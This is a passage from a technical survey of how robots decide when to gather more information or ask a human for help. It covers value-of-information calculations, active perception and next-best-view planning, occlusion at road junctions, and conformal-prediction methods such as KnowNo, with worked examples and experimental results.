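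The expected benefit of looking must also exceed the penalty for it. If that penalty is 2, looking is worthwhile when the chance of a hole is between about 0.0045 and 0.14. The robot should proceed below that range and, if only one look is possible, stop above it. Engineers can calculate both limits in advance, so the robot only has to compare them with its estimated chance of a hole.

Many systems use simpler rules that leave out the stakes. The planner in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (Wu and Yu, 2025) treats a fact about the scene as settled if its probability is above 0.7 or below 0.3. If the probability is between those values and the plan depends on the fact, the robot looks closer or pushes an obstacle aside. This worked well for stacking objects in simulation, where the robot reached its goal in about 91 percent of trials. But the same rule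 would treat a 0.05 chance of a hole as settled and send the robot into the puddle, the worst choice in the table.

Other systems use *entropy*, which measures how spread out the belief is. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot asks its human partner a question when the entropy of its belief about the partner's goal exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is highest just after a question and then falls, so the robot doesn't ask too often. But entropy can be high even when more information wouldn't change what the robot should do. With two possibilities, entropy is greatest when they are equally likely. If the chance of a hole is 0.5, though, a single look at the puddle is useless, because even if the robot sees no hole, the chance is still 0.1, five times the threshold. Similarly, a robot that can't tell whether a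 wall is white or cream has far more entropy about the wall than about a puddle with a 0.05 chance of a hole.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that asks a question only when it expects the answer to improve its next action by more than a set penalty for asking. On simulated household tasks with unstated preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, where the simulated user could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often answered without asking first. A robot can likewise act first when a mistake is easy to undo, such as putting a mug on the wrong shelf, but not when it is hard to undo, such as making a hole in the wrong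 place.

Whether a robot should ask for help depends on how good its own judgement is. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task and must choose a repair. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one adds 10, and asking a question adds 3. The human's answer is right 80 percent of the time, unhelpful 15 percent and wrong 5 percent. If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40 percent of the time, the average penalty is 7.0 for acting on it and 5.4 for asking. If the diagnosis is right 80 percent of the time, the averages are 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. Asking is better when the diagnosis is right less than about 59 percent of the time. This threshold rises to 82 percent if a question adds only 1 and falls to 24 percent if it adds 6. If a question adds 10, the robot should never ask.

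When Pathak and Krishna gave this choice to vision-language models, a fourfold change in the penalty for asking a question did not change how often the models asked. The models' stated confidence was also unrelated to whether their diagnoses were right. A designer who applies the threshold therefore has to use accuracy measured on past cases rather than the model's stated confidence.

The same experiments illustrate how much the value of an observation depends on the sensor. When an object had slipped out of the simulated gripper, no classifier using camera images identified the cause more than 55 percent of the time, while one using the robot's force measurements did so 99 percent of the time. The gap is partly a result of the experiments' design, because the causes were weak grip, a heavy object and a slippery surface, none of which a camera can detect directly. But cameras on real robots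 have the same limitation, so taking another picture to identify such a cause would almost never be worthwhile.

### Several looks and questions in a row

So far, the robot has looked or asked once before acting. It can also look, consider the result, look again from somewhere else and then decide to ask. A POMDP can model any such sequence, as well as uncertainty about the human. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), the hidden state includes the operator's expertise and whether help is likely to be useful.

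The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of looks the robot can take. Many systems therefore calculate only one step ahead, as if the robot had to act straight after the next observation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do this because exact planning is impractical for conversations in ordinary language. Calculating only one step ahead can make a robot give up too soon.

Suppose no operator is available and the first look at the puddle sets off an alarm. The chance of a hole is now 0.32, and stopping costs 20. If the robot looks again from a third side and the result is clear, the chance falls to 0.05, which is still above the threshold of 0.02. The robot would stop whatever it saw, so the second look has no value in a one-step calculation. But another clear result would lower the chance to 0.006, and the robot should then proceed. If it plans to look up to twice more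 and stop at the next alarm, its expected cost is 15.4, including the cost of looking. The one-step calculation misses this saving because the second look can change the robot's decision only if a third look follows.

Planning only one step ahead also undervalues the first look, putting its expected loss at 9.8. The best policy is to keep looking until the numbers of clear results and alarms differ by two, then proceed if there are more clear results or stop if there are more alarms. This takes 2.4 looks on average and reduces the expected loss to 6.7. Kaelbling and colleagues found a rule of the same form for a tiger behind one of two doors, which is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other. If each listen is right only 65 percent of the time instead of 85 percent, the difference has to be five. These results all assume that errors are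 independent, which the repeated alarms from the plastic bag under the van were not.

One-step choice, which picks the best next observation every time, works well when each new observation helps less than the one before. It then achieves at least about 63 percent of the best possible result. Krause and Guestrin, in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014), prove that the value of information does not always diminish in this way, because it may take several observations to justify a change of action. *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (2017) points to a related problem, that two signals can be uninformative separately but very informative together. For example, a robot learns little about a box's weight by weighing it on a scale with an unknown offset, and nothing about it by reading the empty scale. With both readings, it can calculate the weight by subtracting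 one from the other.

Heckerman and colleagues propose a partial remedy that takes little computation. If no single test is worth doing, their method ranks the tests and calculates the value of the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth doing, the method runs the first test in it and repeats the calculation with the new result. After the alarm at the puddle, two more looks together give an expected cost of 16.2, which is less than 20, so the robot looks again.

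Small problems can be solved exactly. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, describe a search-and-rescue drone that may be unable to tell whether it can fly through smoke or past a net. It works out the best path under each combination of answers and ignores any obstacle that doesn't affect any of these paths. It then uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the states where the path is settled, to find the order of questions with the lowest total penalty. Each interruption adds a penalty of 10, plus 1 for each obstacle it covers, so it is often better to ask about two obstacles at once. In flight tests the drone completed every task with an average of 1.3 questions, compared with 2.7 for a version that asked about everything. A version that never asked succeeded a third of the time.

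The method treats every human answer as true, so in the puddle example it would ignore the fact that the human misses 2 percent of holes. It also keeps asking until only one path is left, even if the remaining paths are almost equally good. A full value-of-information calculation would stop once the best remaining question could save less flying time than it would take to ask.

### Objections to the calculation

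In the puddle example, one company bore all the consequences. In the parked van example, driving on puts a child at risk, stopping delays the drivers behind, and asking takes up an operator's time. It is not obvious that these consequences should be measured on one scale, or who is entitled to set their relative weights. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set the weights, which is reasonable when the user also answers the questions and puts up with the mistakes. In a car, the same approach would let a passenger decide how much a pedestrian's safety counts.

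Declining to set a rate doesn't avoid the problem, though. A car that passes the van at 20 km/h instead of 10 trades risk to the child for time, and it is better for the designers to know the rate. They may not have to agree on it exactly. If everything else at the puddle stays the same, asking once has a lower total cost than proceeding, stopping or looking once for any cost of a hole between about 90 and 15,600, so people whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred could still agree that the robot should ask. A single total doesn't show who bears the remaining risk. The policy with the lowest total cost may leave most of it with pedestrians, who get nothing out of the trip, so there is a good case for adding up their risk separately and limiting it.

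Averages can also hide rare disasters. Asking has an average loss of 5.36 per puddle, but one time in a thousand it ends with the robot in a hole. A *worst-case* rule ignores probabilities and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. At a puddle that action is always to stop, even on the resurfaced street, so the robot would never cross one. On a road the rule may not give an answer, because stopping in a lane can also end in a serious crash. Someone then has to consider how likely each crash is, which the rule was meant to avoid.

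*Tail-risk* rules are a compromise. A common one, *conditional value at risk*, averages the cost over only the worst share of cases. Stopping at the puddle always costs 20. Asking costs 26.6 on average in the worst tenth of cases but 14.8 in the worst fifth, so the robot should stop if the rule uses a tenth and ask if it uses a fifth. Choosing that share is as much a value judgement as choosing the cost assigned to a hole, and it is harder to explain to the people affected.

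Another option is to minimise the expected cost while capping the chance of disaster. Suppose the company refuses to lose a robot more than once in 10,000 puddles. Asking the human is not enough to meet this limit. If the robot also looks whenever the human sees no hole, and their errors are independent, the chance falls to one in 10,000 and the expected cost rises from 5.36 to 8.2. On expected cost alone, the extra look would be worthwhile only if losing a robot cost more than about 4,160. The cap therefore means the company is in effect valuing a robot at more than four times its repair bill. It may have good reasons to, but it should then reconsider using 1,000 as the cost of losing one.

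The hardest objection to answer is that the list of possible states may be incomplete. Heckerman and colleagues assume that their hypotheses cover every possibility, and Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of the world. The robot's model includes only two possibilities, a hole or no hole, but the puddle might be a film of rainwater over fresh concrete. The calculation assigns no value to checking for concrete, because the model leaves that possibility out. A check for holes would find none, and the robot would drive into the concrete more confident than before.

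Designers can add a state for "something else", with a small probability and a large penalty. On the resurfaced street, adding 0.0045 for unlisted hazards raises the total chance of trouble to 0.005, which is just enough to make a look worthwhile. But this assumes that the look detects unlisted hazards as reliably as holes, and for wet concrete it probably doesn't. The 0.0045 is also a guess, and here it determines what the robot does. A company can improve the estimate by counting how often its robots encounter things that their models left out, and the robot can raise it when a monitor flags the scene as unfamiliar. The robot can also put one wheel in slowly, if it can still back out.

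## Moving the sensors to get a better view

A robot that decides to look again must also choose where to look from. Active perception means choosing movements or sensor settings to perceive better. Bajcsy's *Active perception* (1988) describes it as a search for the sequence of steps that minimises a loss while gathering the most information. Each step depends on how the machine currently interprets the scene, whereas a thermostat responds only to a raw measurement.

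*Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) traces the idea back to a 1970 thesis in which a computer adjusted its own camera. It defines an active perceiver as an agent that knows why it wants to sense something, then chooses what to sense and how, when and where to do it. Its example is a robot making a salad. A program that recognises knives 90 percent of the time is good enough for searching a photo library, but a robot that relied on it would pick up the wrong object one time in ten. If the robot can't see a knife, it can move, or shift the bowl that is hiding one.

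*Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) counts perception as active only if the robot chooses its movement partly for what it expects to see, then uses the result in a later decision. Getting new images isn't enough, since a robot following a fixed route gets them constantly.

### One next-best-view cycle

*Next-best-view planning* chooses one viewpoint at a time. *Active Robotic Perception for Disease Detection and Mapping in Apple Trees* (2026) gives a typical cycle for an orchard robot:

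1. Update the map with the latest sensor data.
2. List candidate viewpoints and drop any that the robot can't reach safely.
3. Predict how much information each remaining viewpoint would add.
4. Subtract a penalty for the movement needed to get there.
5. Move to the viewpoint with the highest score, and start again.

The usual measure of information is the fall in entropy. For a belief $b$ over states $s$, the entropy in bits is

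$$H(b) = -\sum_s b(s)\,\log_2 b(s)$$

and the score of a viewpoint $v$ is

$$U(v) = H(b) - \mathbb{E}_o\,[H(b \mid o, v)] - \lambda\, C(v)$$

where $o$ is what the robot might see from there, $C(v)$ is the cost of the movement and $\lambda$ is its weight. The first two terms together are the *information gain*.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a mug that is equally likely to be behind a vase, in the sink, on the draining board or in a closed cupboard. Four equal possibilities have an entropy of 2 bits. Viewpoint A is 1 metre away and shows the space behind the vase. There is a 1/4 chance that the mug is there, which would leave no uncertainty, and a 3/4 chance that three places remain, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. Viewpoint B is 4 metres away and shows both the sink and the draining board. It has a 1/2 chance of finding the mug and otherwise leaves two places, or 1 bit. With a movement penalty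 of 0.25 bits per metre, the scores are:

| Viewpoint | Expected entropy afterwards | Information gain | Movement penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.19 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The robot goes to A and finds nothing behind the vase. Three places are left, and B now has a gain of 1.58 bits, because if the mug is neither in the sink nor on the draining board, it must be in the cupboard. If B is still 4 metres away, its score is 0.58, so the robot goes there. The mug's location is then certain, so no viewpoint offers any gain and the robot can stop looking, even if it has not seen the mug.

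With a weight below about 0.23 bits per metre, the robot would have gone to B first. There is no natural way to convert between bits and metres, so designers usually have to tune the weight by trial and error. Using the value of information instead avoids this problem, but only if the designer can quantify how bad each mistake would be.

### When the robot has seen enough

Much of the entropy in a robot's map may have no bearing on its task. Mapping robots often divide space into small cubes, each with a probability of being occupied. A cube with a probability of 0.5 adds 1 bit of entropy whether it is behind a vase that could hide the mug the robot is looking for or under a radiator. If the robot scores views by how much entropy it expects them to remove, looking under the radiator can score highly even if the mug is unlikely to be there.

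One remedy is to count only information about the target. The planner in *Receding-Horizon Next-Best-View Planning for Highly Occluded Target Perception* (2026) does this for a region known to contain the target. It plans several views ahead, moves to the first, then discards the rest and plans again with the new image. It stops when it has enough information about the target or has used up its sensing budget. The planner in *Active Next-Best-View Optimization for Risk-Averse Path Planning* (2025) instead stops when the expected gain from another view falls below a threshold. The paper proves that later views add less to the planner's model than earlier ones. Neither stopping rule depends on whether the remaining uncertainty could change what the robot does.

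Da Silva Barros and colleagues propose a *task-sufficiency* criterion for a robot with a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base. The robot would store each candidate object's location, category, detection confidence and time of observation. The criterion would combine uncertainty about the objects, the space and the task. Low detection confidence might lead the robot to inspect an object more closely, and several similar candidates might lead it to ask the user. If asked to fetch the empty boxes, it could lift the boxes and compare their weights. It would act once its confidence passed a set threshold. For "collect all the mugs", high confidence about the mugs already found wouldn't be enough, because the robot would also need to determine whether an unopened cupboard could contain another. The proposal is still untested and doesn't specify how to set the threshold.

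Wu and Yu measured in simulation how much their simpler confidence threshold helps. The robot can make up to two attempts to gather information, by moving a virtual camera closer or pushing an obstacle aside, before it has to plan with what it knows. Each attempt removed about 29 percent of the remaining uncertainty on average, so two would reduce it from 0.5 to about 0.25. On one stacking task with household objects, the robot succeeded in 88 percent of 50 trials, compared with 78 percent when it could not gather information. The difference is only five trials, and elsewhere the paper gives the drop as 15 percent.

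A threshold of 0.6 worked best on this task. Success fell to 78 percent at 0.5, where almost every fact counts as settled and the robot hardly ever looks. It was also 78 percent at 0.9, and Wu and Yu attribute the decline at high thresholds to excessive looking. They also derive a formula for the best threshold and report a result of 0.73, but putting their fitted values into the formula gives about 0.21, so the trials are a better guide.

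Current AI models more often stop looking too soon. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested five general-purpose models by having them control a robot in simulated kitchens. The robot had to find, inspect or test objects, then press a button when the model judged the task complete. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 23 percent of 500 episodes. The three best models succeeded in 72 to 81 percent of separate tests of the necessary skills when they were given the hidden information, so handling was not the main problem.

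Among those three models, 43 to 46 percent of failures happened because the robot never gathered the evidence it needed. In more than a quarter of all failures, the robot had never opened the drawer, cabinet, box or cover that hid a needed object. It had usually seen the hiding place in at least five images, so a checklist of unopened places would probably help more than a better camera. When the task was to find an odd parcel by weighing, the robot made most of its wrong choices before the weighings could have shown which parcel was odd.

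### Policies that control their own camera or gaze

Next-best-view planners usually treat looking as a separate stage from handling objects. *Act, Sense, Act* (2026) criticises them for this and for needing many rounds of looking. In several newer systems, one network controls both the camera and the arms. *ActiveScale* (2026) describes a policy that sets the positions of two grippers and a movable camera. *ActiveWAM* (2026) gives a two-armed robot a camera that turns and tilts. The robot's available actions include keeping the camera still when the current view is good enough.

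Letting a robot move its camera can greatly improve its success rate. In *SaPaVe* (2026), a robot with a fixed head camera had an average success rate of 36 percent. Adding wrist cameras raised this to 52 percent, and letting the policy move the head camera instead raised it to 75 percent. Doing both gave 73 percent, so the wrist cameras added no benefit once the head camera could move.

A robot can learn where to point its camera without human demonstrations of gaze. For *Eye, Robot*, Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025) recorded people operating a robot arm in view of a 360-degree camera, so that software could later simulate a smaller camera pointed in any direction. They then used reinforcement learning to train a gaze policy, rewarding it when its view helped the arm's policy predict the operator's movements. In a separate test, a gaze policy rewarded for centring the target in the image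 found a towel outside the motorised camera's initial view 87 percent of the time, in 1.8 seconds on average.

The follow-up, *EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026), uses a pair of fixed cameras and simulates eye movements by warping the images and enlarging the area of interest. On seven real tasks, average success was about 67 percent, compared with 27 percent for a policy that used the same cameras without gaze. Fixed cameras can't see behind objects, so the improvement comes from using the available detail better. Clutter remained a problem. With colourful distractors on the table, the robot completed 17 of 75 trials, though a version with wrist cameras completed only 8.

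These experiments show that controlling the view helps a robot act, but they don't show that the robot looks around because it is uncertain. *Act, Sense, Act* argues that most policies learned by imitation treat camera movement as an extension of head position rather than a way to resolve uncertainty. For example, a policy may turn its camera towards the sink because the mug was usually there in training.

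### Moving objects to see behind them

Sometimes a robot can't see what it needs to from any viewpoint it can reach, so it has to open a door or move something. Searching for an object by moving others out of the way is called *mechanical search*. *Map Space Belief Prediction for Manipulation-Enhanced Mapping* (2025) points out that a robot with a fixed camera may move objects unnecessarily, since the target may already be visible from another angle.

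*MS-MEM* (Shi, Mücke and colleagues, 2026) compares views, pushes and grasps on a single scale for a robot arm mapping a crowded shelf. For each possible push or grasp, a network predicts how the map would change, and the system estimates how much the best view afterwards would reveal. It then subtracts a penalty for disturbing parts of the shelf that are already well mapped. Lifting out a box that blocks the view is penalised only if it displaces anything else.

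In simulation, the penalty reduced the total displacement of objects from 1.23 to 0.71 metres and slightly reduced accuracy in identifying what was where. On a real shelf, the full system correctly recognised 44 of roughly 70 objects, compared with 40 when the robot could push but not grasp and 38 when it could grasp but not push. Grasping alone displaced objects the least, by 0.20 metres compared with 0.41 for the full system and 0.57 for pushing alone, but it left twice as many objects undiscovered as the full system.

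Moving an object can also disturb what the robot was trying to protect. In one task used by Liu and colleagues, the robot had to read labels on the undersides of mugs, some of which contained balls. All three of the models studied in detail sometimes tipped the balls out to read the label, but they used the empty bowl provided for the balls in only 2 to 8 of 50 episodes. The robot got a loose ball back in only 4 of 38 attempts. Disturbances of this kind caused 7 to 13 percent of the three models' failures across all tasks. A robot should therefore try a new viewpoint first if one might be enough, and prepare for spills before it tips anything.

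### Redundant, slow and outdated looks

A second look from the same place often repeats the first one's errors, as with the plastic bag under the van. A planner that doesn't account for these repeated errors may keep looking from the same spot. The drone planner in *SkySearcher* (2026) avoids this by rewarding another look at a promising area only if it comes from a new angle. Physical tests can be redundant too. In a puzzle where the robot had to find out by trial which bolts were blocked, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 pulled the same blocked bolt at least three times in 12 of its 26 failed attempts.

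A search can also use up the time available. GPT-6.1 Sol, another model in the kitchen tests, reached the limit of 200 decisions in nearly a fifth of its failed episodes. A movement penalty discourages long trips but doesn't account for a deadline, so the planner also needs to reserve enough time to finish the task.

The scene may change while a sensor points elsewhere. Suppose a robot with one turning camera sees that a pavement is empty, and people arrive at random every 20 seconds on average. If the camera then turns away for five seconds, the chance that somebody has arrived is about 22 percent. *ActiveWAM* describes a policy that receives each image along with its age. A planner with an explicit belief can instead become less certain about areas while they are unobserved. The entropy of its belief about the pavement then rises again, which gives the planner a reason to check the pavement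 before the robot crosses.

### Edging forward at a junction

A car at a junction may need a better view before it can join or cross the road, and sometimes it only has to wait for one. In a simulated left turn in *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (2024), a stopped vehicle blocked the view of the oncoming lanes. The self-driving car approached cautiously, allowing for traffic it couldn't see, and waited until the view was clear. If a parked van is blocking the view, waiting won't help, so the car has to move.

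Sometimes a vehicle can avoid a crash only by seeing another road user earlier. *OnCue* (2026) generates simulated conflicts with hidden road users, then repeats each one with the obstacles made transparent but still solid. In some cases, its search for a safe manoeuvre succeeds only in the transparent version. With opaque obstacles, none of the manoeuvres tested would avoid the conflict once the road user comes into view.

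How far the car needs to edge forward depends on the geometry. Suppose a van is parked on the main road, with its nearest corner 3 metres to one side of the car's sensor. Approaching traffic passes 1.5 metres out from the van's side. If the sensor is $d$ metres short of the line along the van's outer side, it can see

$$3\left(1 + \frac{1.5}{d}\right)$$

metres along the path of that traffic. The view is 6 metres at $d = 1.5$, 12 metres at $d = 0.5$ and 48 metres at $d = 0.1$. At 50 km/h an approaching car covers about 42 metres in three seconds, so if the waiting car needs three seconds to get across, it must move almost level with the van's side. Most of the improvement comes in the last half metre, which is a good reason to move in small steps and check after each one.

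The same movement can put the car in danger. If its sensor is on the roof, 2 metres behind the front bumper, the bumper is 1.9 metres beyond the van's side by the time the sensor can see 48 metres. That puts the bumper in the path of the traffic the car is looking for, and it would reach the path of a cyclist passing close to the van even sooner. Moving sideways for a better angle takes the car off its intended path. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) objects to planners that do this, because expert drivers usually keep to their path at junctions with a blocked view. Sensors on the car's front corners largely avoid both problems, because they can see past the van before the bumper passes the van's outer side.

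## Deciding when to ask a human and what to ask

A better view can show a robot that there are two bowls on the counter, but not which one its user wants microwaved. Only the user knows, and a wrong guess could start a fire if one of the bowls is metal. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask. Much of the later research on robots' questions builds on KnowNo.

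### KnowNo and its guarantee

KnowNo is for robots that plan with a language model. Given the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave", it works like this:

1. The language model reads the instruction and a written description of the objects in view, then proposes four different next steps, such as using the plastic bowl or the metal one. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
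2. The model picks an option by letter, and its probability for each letter serves as its confidence in that option. The probability of a whole sentence would be a poor substitute because it depends heavily on the sentence's length.
3. Conformal prediction removes the options whose confidence is too low.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the human to choose between them, and the human stops the robot if none is right.

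If the human always chooses correctly, the robot picks the wrong step only when the right one is missing from the set of options. So if the set includes the right step 85 percent of the time, the robot chooses correctly at least 85 percent of the time.

The ordinary conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, but they normally have only one. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter version, which has a 99 percent chance of holding for the set actually collected. With their 400 calibration examples, they must set the threshold to aim for about 89 percent in order to guarantee 85 percent. Labelling the examples took about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

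Tasks with several steps need a different calculation. If each of three sets had an independent 85 percent chance of containing the right option, all three would contain it only 61 percent of the time. The steps also aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot faces next. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration example and scores it by the lowest confidence the model gave to the right option at any step. If that value passes the threshold, the right option passes at every step. The robot can then use one threshold throughout, and the 85 percent chance applies to the entire task.

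In the first of three main experiments, a simulated arm moved blocks and bowls after vague instructions such as "a few blocks" or "next to the green bowl". Across 200 trials in each setting, KnowNo came closest overall to its 85 percent target. The other two experiments used real robots. One robot sorted toy food by preferences it only partly knew, with a target of 75 percent, and the other handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85 percent. Ren and colleagues mainly compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their total passes a chosen level. They tuned that level so that both methods chose the right plan equally often.

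| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | Never |

Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo reduced help by 10 to 24 percent across all the experiments. The robot still asked at least one question in 92 percent of the food-sorting tasks. In the kitchen it completed only 76 percent of tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and not the robot's ability to carry it out. A weaker language model, GPT-3.5, also met the 85 percent target for plans but needed help in 86 percent of tasks. KnowNo also ignores the stakes, so it may ask even when a mistake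 would matter less than the interruption.

The guarantee depends on accurate human help, which the experiments assumed, but people sometimes answer wrongly. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), which did not involve robots, users answered 73 percent of questions correctly and 17 percent wrongly, and were unsure about the rest. Wrong answers took about as long as right ones on average, so a quick reply does not indicate a correct one. If the human in the kitchen had answered one question in ten wrongly, the share of correct plans would have fallen from 87 to about 81 percent, below the target.

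KnowNo also assumes that the written description of the scene is correct. If the vision system labels the metal bowl as plastic, the robot may not detect that it needs to ask.

### Ambiguous instructions and ambiguous scenes

Robotics papers often use "uncertainty" and "ambiguity" interchangeably. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes them with two example instructions. A robot told to pick up a toy car that it can't see is uncertain about the scene. If it is told to bring "the small box", the instruction itself is ambiguous. But whether an instruction is ambiguous can depend on the scene, since "the cup" is clear enough if there is only one. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) points out that directions can also change meaning with the viewpoint of the robot or the user.

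A user can clear up an ambiguous instruction without seeing the scene, because the robot only needs to know what the user wants. A question about the scene is useful only if the human can see or already knows something the robot doesn't. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, compared looking with asking on a robot arm with a camera on its hand. They ran each method once in each of nine tabletop scenes.

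In five scenes, the requested object was in view but a detail that identified it was hidden or too small to read. The version that could move its camera found the right object every time without asking. Two versions that could only ask were also right every time, with one question each, because the user knew which object was meant. Looking was not always quicker than asking, since the robot needed 16 new views to find the volume number on a book.

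In two other scenes, the requested medicine box was outside the camera's view. The version that could move found it both times. The two versions that asked the user failed because they could offer only objects they had already seen.

A remote helper who sees only the robot's image may interpret it better than the robot does, but can't see what the image leaves out, such as the footpath hidden from the delivery car. So before asking, the robot should check whether one of its own sensors can answer the question. When Pathak and Krishna gave six vision-language models a ten-line summary of the force readings from a failed grasp, four diagnosed the cause more often than they would have by always guessing the most common one. None did so from camera images. The human in these simulations was a script that knew the true cause, so they didn't test whether a real person could have worked it out from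 the video.

### Acting, asking or learning

KnowNo's question assumes that the robot can do whatever the human chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop this assumption. Their robot generates ten possible movements, and a learned model predicts what each would lead to. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words and then judges which of them fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction again produces a set:

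- If the set contains one movement, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains more than one option, the robot asks what the user meant.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a human to guide the arm, and engineers use the correction to train it further.

A vision-language model can be overconfident about what an instruction means. Suppose a user tells a robot to put a block in the hole on the user's dominant-hand side, and all ten candidate movements put it in the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model tends to approve them, as if every user were right-handed. Yuan and colleagues have the model first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then score the outcomes under each one. Because the user might be left-handed, "none of the above" then gets some weight, so the robot may ask.

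The researchers calibrated the system on 80 pairs of starting scenes and instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85 percent. In 20 trials with ambiguous instructions to put a cup in one of two bins, an uncalibrated version succeeded 10 times and did the wrong thing 8 times. The calibrated version succeeded 13 times, did the wrong thing twice, and correctly asked for help in the other 5 trials. After further training, it succeeded 16 times but did the wrong thing 4 times.

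With this method, humans had to intervene in 6 percent of the steps in the cup task, compared with 10 percent when a human watched and took over at will, and 16 percent when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. These figures count a spoken question as a single step, so they reflect the effort of guiding the arm more than the annoyance of being asked questions. The method also assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct. If the model wrongly predicts that the block will go in, nothing prompts the robot to ask.

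#### Questions about obstacles

The search-and-rescue drone built by Fang and colleagues first settles which object the user means, because the destination determines which obstacles matter. It then asks only about obstacles that could change its path. In one flight test, the user asked for the medicine "from the box" without saying which box. A version of the drone that never asked questions flew to the nearest box, which was only an obstacle.

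The drone then chooses the order of its questions. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a short route is open only if the drone can pass both a fire and a net, and that the chance it can pass is 5 percent for the fire and 50 percent for the net. The drone's usual penalty is 10 for each interruption plus 1 for each obstacle it asks about. Asking about the fire first adds a penalty of 11, and 95 percent of the time the answer rules out the route and no second question is needed, so the expected total is 11.55. The total is 12 if the drone asks about both at once, and 16.5 on average if it asks about the net first. The drone should therefore ask first about the obstacle most likely to rule out the route.

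In simulation, the drone succeeded in every scenario and asked 57 percent fewer questions than a version that asked about everything. A version that never asked succeeded in 71 percent of simple scenarios and 40 percent of complex ones. But a question about the scene, such as one about smoke, is worth asking only if the operator knows more than the drone's camera shows.

#### Predicting whether help will be useful

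A robot can get stuck in a place where human advice won't help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* describes a policy for robots that explore, which takes this into account. A neural network learns to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much it will make after a human intervenes. Learning these predictions improves the network's internal representation of the situation. The robot decides whether to ask using two other outputs, which estimate the long-term value of asking and of carrying on.

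Under a simpler policy, the robot asked for help whenever the first prediction was low and the second was high. With simulated novice operators, the robot explored an average of 205 square metres under this policy, compared with 217 under the full policy and 190 under a fixed rule. Under the fixed rule, the robot asked for help when it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new in 10 seconds.

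The researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without human help. Help increased the area explored by 7.7 square metres on average.

Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors while also checking its object labels. In ten-minute sessions, the robot asked for help an average of 10.7 times under the learned policy and 17 times under the fixed rule. It explored 678 square metres under the learned policy, compared with 596 under the fixed rule. People responded and the robot then made progress after 63 percent of the learned policy's requests, compared with 47 percent of the fixed rule's.

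### Wording the question

In one of the scenes used by Liu and Yang, three medicine boxes stand on a table, containing allergy tablets, a probiotic and digestive tablets. The user hasn't said which one to fetch. A robot could ask in three ways:

| Form | Question |
|---|---|
| Yes/no | Do you mean the box on the right with the coloured pattern? |
| Choice | Would you like the allergy tablets, the probiotic or the digestive tablets? |
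| Open | What do you need the medicine for? |

The yes/no question is the easiest to answer and interpret, but a "no" leaves two possible boxes. If all the boxes are equally likely, asking about them one at a time takes 1.7 questions on average for three boxes and 5.4 for ten. Yes/no questions also don't allow for answers the robot didn't expect. In another scene, the user replied to a yes/no question by naming the medicine, and the robot repeated its question. In a third, the requested box was out of view, and the robot asked a muddled question that described one object as both a black object and a white medicine box. The user said yes, and the robot chose the wrong box.

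A multiple-choice question can establish what the user wants in one turn if the list is complete and the user recognises the options. The robot may need a better view before it can write a good list. Liu and Yang's robot could at first describe the boxes only by position and appearance, but after moving its camera it could read out their names. The user then asked for something to treat stomach and intestinal problems. That request rules out the allergy tablets but arguably fits both of the other boxes, so a careful robot would ask again.

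An open question is the best of the three when the right answer may not be on the robot's list, but the robot must be able to understand the reply. Pathak and Krishna tested this by having their scripted human describe what happened, for example that the object "kept sliding right out of the fingers", instead of naming a cause from the robot's list. One model's accuracy after asking fell from 79 to 54 percent and another's from 77 to 48, while two others stayed about as accurate. The two models they studied most closely asked no open questions. Most of their questions asked the human to confirm a suspected cause, usually one that the model already favoured, even when it had just reported that the cause could not be determined.

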